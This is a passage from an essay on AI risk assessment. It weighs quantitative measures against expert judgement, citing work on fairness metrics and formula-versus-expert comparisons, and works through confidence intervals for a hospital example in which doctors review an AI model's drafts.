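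Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, argue for using measurements alongside qualitative judgement. They say a good measurement gives the same value whoever takes it, measures the right thing and gives a better value when the model improves. It should also work for different kinds of model, and a difference between two values should mean a real difference in risk.

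These are sensible standards, but they are hard to meet. Piorkowski and colleagues count more than 70 measures of fairness alone, so an assessor who picks one is making a judgement about what fairness means. The assessor also needs a threshold to decide whether a result is acceptable. Piorkowski and colleagues note that New York City's law on hiring tools requires a bias measurement but sets no value a tool must reach. The measures they discuss need only the model and its data, so none would show that the hospital's doctors sign drafts without reading them.

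Formulas have a strong record against experts. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which formulas did better in 63, experts did better in 8, and the rest were about equal. Much of the formulas' advantage came from consistency. Kahneman and Klein add that a formula needs a trustworthy list of variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, many similar cases, and conditions that won't soon change. Loan applications meet those requirements, but most AI deployments don't yet, because few have good outcome records and vendors keep replacing the models.

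Measurements can be imprecise too. If the hospital's doctors catch three of ten planted errors, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If they catch 30 of 100, the range narrows to 21–40%. Even if the assistant had made no serious errors in the hospital's 400 past cases, its true rate of such errors could still be about 7 per 1,000 cases, or 14 a month at this hospital.

The best items to measure are therefore those with a clear right answer and enough cases to count. At the hospital, the share of 100 planted errors that doctors catch should replace the auditor's opinion of clinician review. The auditor should still judge whether the staff learned the right lesson from last month's incident reports, and write the reasons beside that judgement.
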